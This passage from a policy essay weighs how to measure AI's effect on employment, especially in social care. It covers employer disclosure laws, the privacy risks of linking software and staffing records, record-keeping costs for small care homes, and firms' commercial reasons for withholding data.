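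Disclosure laws, such as the bills before New York's legislature, would collect evidence directly from employers, but an employer's view of the cause of job losses is hard to check. If a law required facts, such as the date a tool went live and the number of funded posts before and after, the disclosures would be easier to audit, and employers would not have to decide whether their software counts as AI.

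Privacy is the strongest objection to linking these records. A file showing that a home care agency bought scheduling software in May and lost one rota planner in August identifies a person. Sweden limits the risk by requiring ethical approval and giving researchers access through the national statistics agency's platform. A statistics agency could also publish results only for groups of employers, but regional averages would then hide changes at the smallest providers, which matters in social care because many providers are small.

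The cost of keeping records matters more to a care home than to a hospital chain. A home with no IT staff would struggle to keep a log of its software, and many of its AI tools come built into products it already uses. Surveying a sample of small employers and collecting full records only from large ones would be cheaper, but it would miss some workplaces that no one else monitors.

Employers and software companies also have commercial reasons to refuse to share data. A licence file could reveal prices, the vendor's customers or a planned reorganisation, and a hospital with an AI clause in its union contract would be giving the union evidence to use against it. Companies currently decide who sees the data. Aslim and colleagues relied on proprietary records from Abridge, which makes the scribe they studied. Their findings may be sound, but a company is more likely to open its records to researchers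 when it expects favourable results. Publishing linked data after a delay would ease some of the worries about secrecy, but a year's delay would remove most of the early warning the data were meant to give.
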